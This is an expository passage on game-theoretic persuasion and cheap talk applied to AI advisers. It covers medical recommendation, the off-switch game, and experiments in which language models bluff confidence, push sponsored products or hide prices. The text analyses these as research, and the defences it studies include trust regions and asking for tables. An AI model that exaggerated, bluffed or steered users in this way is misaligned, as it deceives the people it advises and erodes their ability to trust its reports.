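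An AI that asks for the doctor's finding therefore has to meet extra constraints. She must do best by reporting truthfully, even if she could lie and then disobey the recommendation. In this example, the AI has to make its advice after a negative report less useful. Let s be the share of sick patients with a negative finding for whom it recommends treatment. It can also recommend treatment for an equal number of healthy patients, 6s of the 56 with a negative finding. A doctor who misreports a positive finding and follows the advice then treats 24s sick patients and 1.5s healthy ones, a net benefit of 22.5s over treating nobody. If she tells the truth and treats all 38 patients with a positive finding, her net benefit is 24 − 14 = 10. The largest s for which she still reports truthfully is 10/22.5 = 4/9. The total is then 38 + 12 × 4/9, or about 43.3 treatments, which is again 13/30 of the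 patients.

The AI could allow a larger s if it recommended fewer needless treatments for positive patients, which would make truthful positive reports more rewarding. But for each treatment it gained among negative patients, it would lose almost two among positive ones, so it gains nothing by asking for reports.

This is common when the decision maker has only two actions. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) compare an adviser that asks people for their private information with one that gives everyone the same information. In their model, a person gets ω − r from acting and 0 from not acting, where ω is the unknown state and r is a threshold only the person knows. For example, ω could be the value of a subscription and r the least value at which a customer would buy it. The adviser wants the person to act but may also care somewhat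 about the person's payoff.

They prove that asking gains the adviser nothing under three conditions:

1. The person chooses between two actions.
2. Payoffs are linear in the state, or in some transformation of it, so that only its expected value matters to the person.
3. The private information is independent of the state.

The proof uses a curve showing a customer's expected payoff at each possible cost r. For any fixed way of responding to the messages, the payoff is the expected value received minus r times the chance of buying, which is a straight line in r. Customers choose the best of these lines, so the curve is convex. It must also lie between the payoffs from no information and from full information. Kolotilin and colleagues show that the adviser can produce every such curve by sending everyone the same messages. The slope of the curve gives the chance that each customer buys, so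 the curve also determines the adviser's payoff. The adviser can therefore get the same results without asking customers for r as it can by asking.

They also find that if the costs have a log-concave distribution, such as the bell curve, the adviser does best to reveal the exact state when it is below a threshold and otherwise say only that it is above the threshold. A subscription chatbot would describe a poor match accurately but use the same praise for everything from adequate to excellent. The threshold rises, and customers learn more, if the chatbot's interests move closer to theirs or if customers become more reluctant to buy.

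The doctor's finding does not meet the third condition, because it is evidence about the state. But Kolotilin and colleagues prove in a supplement to their paper that asking still gains nothing when there are only two states. They extend this result to correlated private information under a condition that the doctor's example meets. They also show that asking can help the adviser when there are more than two actions, or when there are at least three states and payoffs are not linear.

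Extra actions matter because they let the adviser bundle information. Suppose a customer can buy no plan, a basic plan or a premium plan. The chatbot could tell one type of customer exactly when the basic plan is worth having, and in return exaggerate the value of the premium plan a little more. Those customers accept the exaggeration because they value the information about the basic plan, while other customers prefer a different bundle. If the only choice were whether to buy a single plan, the chatbot would have no other plan about which to offer better information in exchange. A chatbot that asks many questions before recommending one of several products may therefore be using the answers to steer customers as well as to help them.

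### Advice to several people

An AI that advises more than one person can send the same message to everyone or a different message to each. Computer scientists call these *public* and *private* signalling schemes.

Suppose two doctors, neither with a finding of her own, each give an opinion on whether to treat a patient. Each cares only about whether her own opinion is right, and the hospital treats the patient if either doctor is in favour. With a public message, both doctors favour treatment for the same patients, and the AI can get at most 60 in 100 treated, as before. With private messages, it can get 90:

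| Patients | First doctor hears | Second doctor hears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who need treatment | "treat" | "treat" |
| 30 who do not | "treat" | "do not treat" |
| 30 who do not | "do not treat" | "treat" |
| 10 who do not | "do not treat" | "do not treat" |

Each doctor hears "treat" for 60 patients, half of whom need treatment, so each is only barely willing to follow the advice. But the scheme fails if the doctors compare recommendations. Both hear "treat" only when the patient is sick, so they would learn the result of every scan. Users of the same chatbot could also protect themselves by comparing what it told them. If the hospital required both doctors to agree, the AI would get 60 treatments with either kind of message.

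Sometimes one person's best action depends on what others do. Bergemann and Morris study a government that wants two firms to invest. If each firm benefits when the other invests, the government does best with a public message, because a firm that hears "invest" then knows the other heard it too. If each firm is worse off when the other invests, private messages work better.

Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, ask how hard it is to compute the adviser's best scheme. They assume that each person chooses between two actions and is unaffected by the others' choices, and that the adviser never loses by persuading one more person. When the adviser messages each person privately, fast algorithms find the best scheme if the adviser cares only about how many people it persuades, or if each extra person is worth at least as much as the one before. If each extra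 person is worth less than the one before, a fast algorithm can guarantee about 63% of the best possible payoff, minus an arbitrarily small error.

Good schemes are much harder to compute when messages are public than when they are private. With public messages, computing a scheme that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, even if the adviser's payoff is a sum over the people it persuades. With private messages, each person's constraint depends only on how often that person hears each recommendation in each state. A public message gives everyone the same information about the state, so it has to satisfy the constraints of all the people the adviser wants to persuade at once. The problem gets easier if people will follow advice that is slightly worse for them than the alternative. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) gives an approximation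 algorithm for this case, which lets the adviser choose the action of anyone who is close enough to indifferent.

These results also apply to one person with several decisions. Yachbes and Tardos point out that each yes-or-no question can be treated as a separate person who sees the same message as the others. The engineer reviewing six patches is mathematically equivalent to six people reading one public report. The hardness result doesn't guarantee protection, because it concerns the worst case across all problems of this kind, and an AI may still find a very effective scheme for a particular problem.

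### When both sides share a goal

Private information on both sides causes problems even when the AI and the person have exactly the same goals. In the *off-switch game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), an AI assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop it. If the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant never loses anything by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared payoff but lets each side see something the other does not.

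In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
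|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. If the person has version 1.0, running the code gives her (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. If she has version 2.0, running the code gives her (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The two do better if the assistant runs old-version code immediately and waits only when the code is for the new version. When it waits, the person still approves the code on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the best the two can achieve. The assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is rational and shares its goal.

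The improvement comes from what she can learn when the assistant waits. If it waits every time, she learns nothing about the code from its request for approval. If it waits only with new-version code, she can infer the version from the request and avoid the crash, which would mean a loss of 5. The drawback is that the assistant runs some old-version code on the wrong system, but this means a loss of only 1.

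If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, it could wait every time and leave every decision to her. She would approve only the two cases with positive payoffs, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can always defer without losing anything if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything relevant that it knows.

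Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait every time. She approves only version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant does better by running type A code at once and waiting only with type B. She can then stop type B code on version 1.0, where running it would have a payoff of -5, and approve it on the other two versions. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant had kept waiting every time. Her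 extra information makes this more precise plan possible, but it works only if she can infer from the wait that the code is type B.

Giving the assistant a larger but still limited set of possible messages can also make it defer less. So a developer who gives users a better dashboard, or gives an agent a short status field, cannot assume that the agent will ask for permission more often.

Garber and colleagues assume that asking for approval does not itself lower the shared payoff and that the two sides interact only once. They leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice. They also warn that the shared payoff may leave out part of what the person wants, in which case an assistant that acts alone to maximise it could still do harm. If a coding agent acts without asking, an engineer cannot tell from that alone whether its goal differs from hers or whether it is staying silent so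 that the requests it does make are more informative.

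## What if the adviser is not bound to a known rule?

If the treatment-seeking AI can choose its words after reading each scan, the doctor learns nothing from it and treats nobody. If it were bound to a known rule, it could get 60 out of 100 patients treated.

Suppose she starts by following every recommendation to treat. When the AI reads a healthy patient's scan, it says "treat", because only that recommendation gets the patient treated. It does this for all 70 healthy patients, so everyone gets the same recommendation. She learns nothing from it and stops following it.

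Giving the AI more messages to choose from would not help. The AI will send whichever message gives the best chance of treatment, whether the patient is sick or healthy, so every message it sends must lead to the same chance of treatment. If that chance were above zero, her posterior after each message would have to be at least one half. But her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3, so the chance is zero. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, give this as the only equilibrium outcome of the courtroom version, where the judge acquits every defendant. In an *equilibrium*, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. Economists call talk that carries no information *babbling*.

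Only the AI loses when it cannot commit, since the doctor is right for 70 patients in 100 either way.

### When an adviser benefits from commitment

Kamenica and Lin show that if there are finitely many states and actions, then for almost all payoffs an adviser does strictly better with commitment than with cheap talk exactly when its best committed rule has to randomise. The AI's rule has to randomise, because it recommends treatment for a healthy patient with probability 3/7.

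To see why, suppose the best committed rule never randomises. In each state, the adviser must then like the action it recommends at least as much as any action it recommends in other states. Otherwise it could gain by occasionally recommending the one it prefers, rarely enough that the decision maker would still follow its advice. The adviser therefore has no reason to depart from the rule when it speaks, so it would follow the rule without being bound to it.

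Committing to a known rule benefits the adviser in most cases. With two actions and many states, commitment makes no difference to the adviser for about a quarter of possible payoffs. With three actions, the share falls to about 1 in 27.

A ban on randomising would help the doctor greatly. Kamenica and Lin point out that a prosecutor with commitment who could not randomise would reveal everything, because 30 convictions in 100 are better than none. The doctor would then be right for every patient. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because an AI could pick healthy patients by irrelevant features of their scans instead of at random. Kamenica and Lin describe a school that grades students partly on attributes that matter neither to employers nor to the school. The school never randomises, but two equally good students can get different grades. A hospital that checked only whether its AI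 gave the same answer for the same scan would miss this kind of exaggeration.

### Advice about an amount

The treatment-seeking AI's preferred action is the same whatever the scan shows. Crawford and Sobel studied an adviser whose preferred action changes with the facts but is always somewhat higher than is best for the person being advised. In that case, cheap talk can convey some information.

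Suppose a customer asks a chatbot how much insurance cover to buy. The right amount, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she buys an amount a, her loss is (a − ω)². The chatbot earns slightly more on larger policies, so its loss is (a − ω − b)², where b is its bias. This loss is smallest when she buys ω + b.

The chatbot cannot report exact figures honestly in equilibrium. If she buys whatever amount it names, it will name its target, ω + b, and if she learns to subtract b, it will add 2b. It can be honest in a vaguer report because any exaggeration would have to be large, and might lead her to buy more than the target.

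Suppose the chatbot says only which of N intervals contains ω. She then buys the midpoint of that interval, which minimises her expected squared error. Let t be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, with length ℓ below it and ℓ′ above it. The two midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. If ω is exactly at the boundary, the chatbot must be indifferent between the two reports. Otherwise it would also prefer the wrong report for some values just to one side. Its preferred purchase, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints:

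t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If the shortest has length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. This gives

ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)]/N.

The shortest interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact intervals for four biases. The table's last column gives the customer's average squared error as a share of what it would be without advice.

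| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 42% |

With a bias of 0.12, the chatbot can tell her only whether she needs less or more than 0.26, so she buys either 0.13 or 0.63. Its reports are more precise when she needs little cover, because it has no motive to understate her needs. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it cannot convey anything. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for each bias, but equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, and babbling is always an equilibrium.

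This vagueness also hurts the chatbot. Because she buys the midpoint, her errors within each interval average to zero, so the chatbot's expected loss is her expected squared error plus b². At a bias of b = 0.12, this is 0.0496, compared with 0.0144 if she knew the exact amount. An insurance chatbot that could bind itself to a known rule would therefore choose to reveal everything, and both sides would gain.

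### Does a deployed model have commitment?

Researchers disagree about whether commitment or cheap talk better describes a language model's advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) treat the release of a model as commitment, because the company fixes a version's weights and deploys it, and users then adapt to how it behaves. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose cheap talk, arguing that a language model usually speaks after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind itself to a signalling policy that outsiders can verify.

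Fixed weights bind a model to a rule, at least until the next update. But if the user cannot see the rule and whoever sets it is pursuing their own goal, the result is the same as with cheap talk. Suppose a vendor sets the medical AI's weights before the AI reads any scans, and the doctor cannot inspect them. Her response to "treat" cannot depend on weights she does not know, so the vendor does best to make the AI always say "treat". She expects this and ignores the recommendation. In Kamenica and Lin's formal definition of a cheap-talk equilibrium, the adviser likewise chooses a whole rule that is best for it, taking the decision maker's response as given.

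The case for commitment therefore depends on how well users can learn the rule. Collina and colleagues say that a user observes it indirectly, because she knows which product she is using and how it has responded to her and to others. A doctor can count how often the AI says "treat", but to learn the rule she also needs to find out how many of those patients were sick, which is harder.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbot answers to 117 real product queries, notes that repeating a request can produce different products or sources. It also notes that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. Advertising need not change the answers, but it gives the operator a new incentive, and users cannot tell from last year's answers whether that incentive now affects the model's recommendations.

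Commitment can also be partial, and Kamenica and Lin cite earlier work on mixtures of persuasion and cheap talk. Suppose the doctor thinks the AI follows its published rule with probability χ and otherwise recommends treatment for everyone. Even if the published rule is completely honest, "treat" will on average cover 70(1 − χ) healthy patients along with the 30 sick ones. She will follow the recommendation only if it covers no more than 30 healthy patients on average, so χ must be at least 4/7, or about 57%.

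If χ is above 4/7, the AI can still get its 60 treatments by publishing a rule that exaggerates less. At χ = 0.8, for example, the unbound part of its behaviour adds 14 healthy patients on average, and the published rule can add the other 16. If χ is below 4/7, nobody is treated. A certificate that raised her confidence in the published rule from 50% to 60% would increase the number of treatments from 0 to 60, but she would still be right for 70 patients in 100.

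Commitment is a reasonable description if a hospital tests one version of an AI on patients with known diagnoses and then prevents the vendor from changing that version. Cheap talk is a closer description when someone asks a public chatbot which insurance to buy.

### Choosing a tool after seeing the facts

A company could put a tool between its AI and the user, such as a rating system or an automated mediator. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, study a *principal* who chooses such a tool after learning private information, without having committed to one beforehand. Their *communication device* collects reports from the parties and sends each of them a recommendation. It cannot verify the reports, and the parties cannot communicate outside it.

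They show that an outcome can arise in this setting if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone does best to report truthfully to the device and follow its recommendations.
2. Whatever the principal knows, the principal does at least as well as in some equilibrium with no device, given some belief that the others could hold about what the principal knows. The same equilibrium and belief must work for everything the principal might know.

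The second condition is necessary because the principal can always choose a device that conveys nothing. It is sufficient because the others can respond to any unexpected device by ignoring its messages.

A device of this kind does not help the medical AI. If one report led to more treatments than the other, the AI would make that report for every patient. The device must therefore recommend treatment equally often for sick and healthy patients, so the doctor learns nothing from the recommendation. Koessler and Skreta prove that if a single sender's payoff does not depend on what it knows, the second condition rules out nothing that the first allows. So the AI would do no better if it chose the device before reading the scan. To do better, it would need a device that could read the scan directly.

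When several people receive advice, it can matter whether the adviser chooses how to advise them before or after learning the situation. In one example, a principal promotes a technology to three possible adopters. There are two possible situations, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and only the principal learns which one holds. A principal who could choose the advice tool beforehand would pick one that yields a payoff of 1 in the likelier situation and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.75. But a principal who already knows that the less likely situation holds can get 1 by staying silent, and so would not follow this plan. The only outcome that remains possible has an average payoff of 0.25. A company that designs its advice tool after seeing what its AI has found may therefore do worse than one that designs it beforehand.

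### Language models in the insurance problem

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how language models behave in Crawford and Sobel's game. They gave each model the state to six decimal places, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. They used the four biases in the table above and a bias of zero, with 200 states in each condition. Some prompts were neutral, some included an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and some stressed honesty.

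The original plan covered four models and 12,000 calls. The researchers later added two prompts and four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before they answer. The full study has eight models and 39,569 calls. The researchers excluded Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from the pooled results because 16.4% of its outputs broke the required format.

The models revealed far more about the state than the theory predicts. On a scale from 0 (no information about the state) to 1 (full information), their messages averaged 0.96 at a bias of 0.01, compared with 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, they averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than be honest had a negligible effect.

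The AI advisers typically stated the true value, ω, plus their bias, b, instead of naming an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A customer who knows this can subtract b and recover ω exactly, but one who takes the number at face value will buy ω + b, the amount that best serves the adviser's objective.

The study's simulated reader was a statistical *decoder*, fitted to each model's own messages to predict the state from them. It therefore acted like a decision maker who knows the adviser's rule, which in effect gave the models the commitment that cheap talk lacks. With these payoffs, an adviser with commitment does best to reveal everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues similarly say that the interval equilibrium would have left the models worse off than revealing the state. But the prompt presented the task as a one-shot game, so the result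 does not show that the models worked out that revealing everything was best.

The researchers also told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Their original decoder then gave badly wrong results because it read only the first number in each message. It treated "Interval 7" as the value 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the correct seven-interval boundaries to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the decoder classified the model as using only two intervals. The researchers fixed this by decoding each type of message separately. They also added a check that used no statistical fitting and compared the interval stated in the text with the theory.

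On this check, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never named a correct interval.

The models may partly be recalling the formula, which is standard and probably appears in their training data. As a control, the researchers gave them a false interval count, higher than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false count and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. This is some evidence that Gemini can work out the equilibrium, but GPT-5.5 may only have been producing intervals to match the number it was given.

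### Reputation when advice is repeated

An adviser that expects to be consulted again may be honest to keep its influence. Suppose the doctor always finds out afterwards whether a treated patient needed treatment, and she ignores the AI for good after one needless recommendation. Let δ be how much the AI values a treatment for the next patient compared with one for the current patient. If it exaggerates, it gains one treatment now and none later. If it stays honest, it expects 0.3 treatments for each future patient, which is worth 0.3δ/(1 − δ) today. It is willing to be honest if this is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.77.

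If she discovers only one needless treatment in ten, the AI will be honest only if δ is at least 0.97, which means it values the next patient almost as much as the current one.

Concern for reputation can also make advice worse. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), an honest mechanic avoids recommending engine replacements, even when a car needs one, because dishonest mechanics recommend them so often. Drivers realise this and stop consulting mechanics.

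*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies reputation when an AI agent reports how confident it is that it can do a task. The user can do the task herself, which always works but takes effort, or delegate it to the agent for a fee that is less of a burden to her than the effort. Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, and only the agent knows which. It reports high or low confidence and earns the fee whenever she delegates. She does not know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees a result only if she delegates.

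Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If she expected every agent to be honest, she would take high confidence to mean that the task was easy and put any failure down to bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes fail. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. Unlike a needless treatment in the doctor's case, a failed task doesn't prove that the agent exaggerated.

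How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task, however much it values the future. If one failure would destroy her trust but a success would not, it has to weigh the current fee against the next one. Let w be the weight it puts on the current fee, 1 − w the weight on the next, and ρ its chance of success on a hard task. It bluffs on every hard task if

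w > (1 − w)(1 − ρ).

An adviser more patient than this bluffs on only some of them. Arghal and colleagues show that such an adviser bluffs more often when the user has more trust in its honesty and ability, because she is then more willing to excuse a failure.

The agent may also claim low confidence to avoid being tested, since it cannot be seen to fail at a task the person does herself. It will do this on easy tasks only if she thinks honest agents are a minority.

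### A language model in the Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current fee, which gave 100 conditions. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail.

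The theory predicts even more bluffing than the model showed. In conditions where the only equilibrium is to bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72% of them. Its payoff estimates help explain the gap. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the simulated user would delegate after a high report, although the user was certain to do so. It also underestimated how secure its reputation was. When its payoff estimates for the two reports differed, 95% of the time it chose the report with the higher estimate.

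The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice maths questions, without telling it its chance of success, and let it report any level of confidence. Outside the game, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the game's incentives doubled this gap. Its reports also became less informative, as the difference between its average confidence in correct answers and in wrong ones fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

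Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm as a share of what a user would gain from an honest agent compared with doing every task herself. A user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of that gain. Of this loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so a user who knew exactly how the model distorted its reports would still lose about 48% of the gain. These figures are calculated for an ideal Bayesian user, and nobody has yet measured the loss with real people.

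### Why the two studies point in different directions

Language models revealed almost everything they knew in the insurance study but hid much of it in the Confidence Game. Incentives explain much of the difference. The insurance adviser wants the customer to buy more when she needs more, so its interests partly match hers. The agent in the Confidence Game earns the same fee for delegation whether the task is easy or hard, which puts it in the same position as the treatment-seeking AI. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their insurance experiment cannot show what the models would do if being vague benefited them, and the Confidence Game comes close to testing that.

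The form of the message also affects how much a reader can learn from it. She can correct a number that is exaggerated by a constant amount, but not the phrase "high confidence" when the adviser uses it for both easy and hard tasks. The form cannot be the whole explanation for the lost information, because the model's reports on the maths questions lost information even though it could choose any level of confidence.

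The results also fit a simpler account, in which a model tends to send whatever message would produce the action its incentives favor if the reader took it literally. In the insurance problem, that message is ω + b, which reveals the state because it changes with it. In the Confidence Game, it is "high" for every task. On this account, the openness in the insurance problem is not evidence of honesty, and the same model would be much less informative if its operator paid it a flat commission. Neither study tests this directly, and they used different prompts. A direct test would give the same models both kinds of incentive in otherwise identical tasks.

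### Assistants with a sponsor

Experiments on shopping assistants come closer to commercial use. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions that set a company's advertising revenue against the user's interests. Most models favoured the company in many of the situations. In 83% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in unfavourable comparisons in 24% of cases.

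Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect on buyers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models, and secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Higher placement in search results | 22.4% |
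| Placement first in the chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuasion by the chatbot | 61.2% |
| Persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuasion, with instructions to conceal it | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Because sponsorship was random, the chatbot's promotion of a book was no evidence of its quality, and participants who had been warned could have discounted the promotion. Those who didn't were not necessarily making a mistake, since the chatbot could still look for a sponsored book that matched their tastes. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep the book.

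Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive but its bias harder to detect. Each participant's score was the percentage of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% with open persuasion and 9.5% with concealment. An operator that wanted customers to keep trusting its assistant might choose concealment despite the lower sales.

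Users can protect themselves by asking for facts they can check. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the sponsored-flight test from Wu and colleagues on twelve models and tries short requests a user could add. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table showing each flight's price leaves the assistant less room for unverifiable claims, so its advice is no longer pure cheap talk.

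This protection is weaker if the assistant influences which facts come up. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shopping assistant to study a conflict of interest that affects only the questions it asks. The assistant can ask about a feature where the sponsored product excels and never mention one that the shopper values more. The shopper answers truthfully, and the component that makes the final recommendation has no information about the sponsorship, but it can still recommend a worse product. A traveller who asked for a table of fares and flight times would face the same problem if the assistant had never asked whether she was bringing luggage.

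## How should advice be used when the adviser may be misaligned?

A doctor who knows that her AI favours treatment can discount the word "treat". With an unfamiliar system, she may not know which way its advice leans, or whether it leans at all. Dworczak and Smolin ask how she should use its advice in that case. Their adviser is aligned, and therefore truthful, with a known probability α, and is otherwise misaligned and can send any message. The decision maker settles in advance how she will respond to each message, and chooses the plan with the highest value of

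α × (her expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (her lowest possible expected payoff if it is not).

The second payoff is what she would get from an adviser that knew her plan and tried to hurt her. She need not believe that such an adviser exists. The formula gives the expected payoff that her plan guarantees, whatever a misaligned adviser does. It resembles a criterion that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases.

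### Following the AI or ignoring it

As before, 30 of the doctor's 100 patients need treatment, and she has no evidence of her own. If she follows a truthful AI, she is right for all 100. A misaligned AI whose goal is to hurt her can report every scan backwards, and she is then wrong for all 100. Following the AI therefore guarantees her 100α correct decisions on average, while ignoring it gives her 70. Following it is better only if α is above 0.7.

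She gains nothing by trusting the AI halfway. Suppose she follows "treat" with probability x and otherwise leaves the patient untreated. A truthful AI then adds 30x correct decisions to her 70, and an adversarial one removes 70x, so her guarantee is

70 + 30αx − 70(1 − α)x = 70 + (100α − 70)x.

The best x is 0 if α is below 0.7 and 1 if it is above 0.7. Dworczak and Smolin prove that whenever the decision maker has two actions and no private evidence, the best plan is all-or-nothing, apart from borderline cases.

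They also give a formula for the threshold. Let G be the expected gain from treating only the patients who are better off treated, and L the expected loss from treating only the others. The threshold is the larger of the two divided by their sum, here 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.7. For the stricter doctor, who thinks a needless treatment is three times as bad as a missed one, L rises to 2.1 and the threshold to 0.875. The threshold is lowest, at one half, when G and L are equal. Using an AI that may be misaligned is therefore easiest to justify when the two actions looked about equally good beforehand.

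### When one half is enough

The doctor's threshold of 0.7 is higher than the point at which the AI's messages start to carry information. If the AI is truthful half the time and reports backwards the other half, it says "treat" equally often for sick and healthy patients, so she learns nothing. At α = 0.6 she learns something even from this adversary. Her posterior after "treat" is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.39,

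up from 0.3. But she treats only when her posterior reaches one half, which requires α = 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the advice changes her beliefs without changing what she does.

Dworczak and Smolin show that any α above one half is enough if every piece of information, however slight, is useful to the decision maker. Formally, her best expected payoff must be a strictly convex function of her posterior. The doctor's payoff graph is a V with straight arms, so it fails this condition. The condition would hold if the doctor were choosing a dose and her loss were the squared distance from the right dose, because a small change in her posterior would then change the dose slightly.

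When there are more than two possible states, advice can be worth following at a much lower probability of alignment than when there are two. Suppose one of ten components is faulty, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and an AI that knows which it is names a component to an engineer. If she replaces that component, she is right with probability α, the probability that the AI is aligned, even if a misaligned AI always names a wrong one. On her own she would be right one time in ten, so following the advice helps her once α exceeds 0.1.

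With N states, the threshold lies between 1/N and one half if the adviser has finitely many possible posteriors and all information is useful. It equals 1/N if there are N possible posteriors and none is a weighted combination of the others (the weights may be negative). The AI that identifies the faulty component meets this condition. An AI that can tell only whether the fault is mechanical or electrical has just two possible posteriors, so its threshold is one half even though there are ten components. The threshold is also never below one half for a person with only two actions and no evidence of her own, however many states there are.

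### Trust regions

A decision maker with more ways to respond can trust an adviser partly. Private evidence is one source of such flexibility, because the same report can then lead her to act on some findings and not on others. Dworczak and Smolin prove that her best plan always amounts to choosing a *trust region*, a set of reported probabilities that she is willing to accept. She uses it as follows:

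1. The adviser reports how likely each state is.
2. If the report is inside the trust region, she takes it at face value and combines it with her own evidence by Bayes' rule.
3. If the report is outside, she replaces it with the nearest point on the region's boundary and combines that with her evidence instead.

The distance from a report to its replacement is the expected payoff she would lose by acting on the replacement if the report were correct, so two very different probabilities can be close if they call for much the same action. With two states, the region is an interval around the prior, and she replaces a report outside it with the endpoint on that side.

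This rule works because a misaligned adviser can send any message and so trigger any response in her plan. The harm it can do depends only on which responses the plan contains, not on which message triggers each one. She can therefore assign to each report the response in the plan that would be best if the report were true. A larger region gives her more responses, which helps if the adviser is truthful and hurts if it is not. The probability that the adviser is aligned determines how large the region should be.

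She does not discount moderate reports at all. An adversary does the most damage with reports at the edge of the region or beyond it, so in equilibrium only a truthful adviser sends reports from the interior. She also doesn't need to commit to the plan if the possible reports and her possible findings are finite in number, because the plan is then already her best response to some adversarial strategy.

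### Deciding whether to order a test

Dworczak and Smolin apply this to medical triage. A doctor interviews a patient, an AI reads a preliminary test such as an x-ray, and the doctor decides whether to order further tests. Half of the patients are sick. The interview alone would give her a probability of sickness that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so would the x-ray alone. If ordering a test for a sick patient and not ordering one for a healthy patient are equally valuable, the lower end of the trust region for α above one half is

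[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α),

and the upper end is one minus this. The last column below gives the share of a truthful AI's reports that fall outside the region.

| Alignment probability | Trust region | Truthful reports outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.50 only | all |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 72% |
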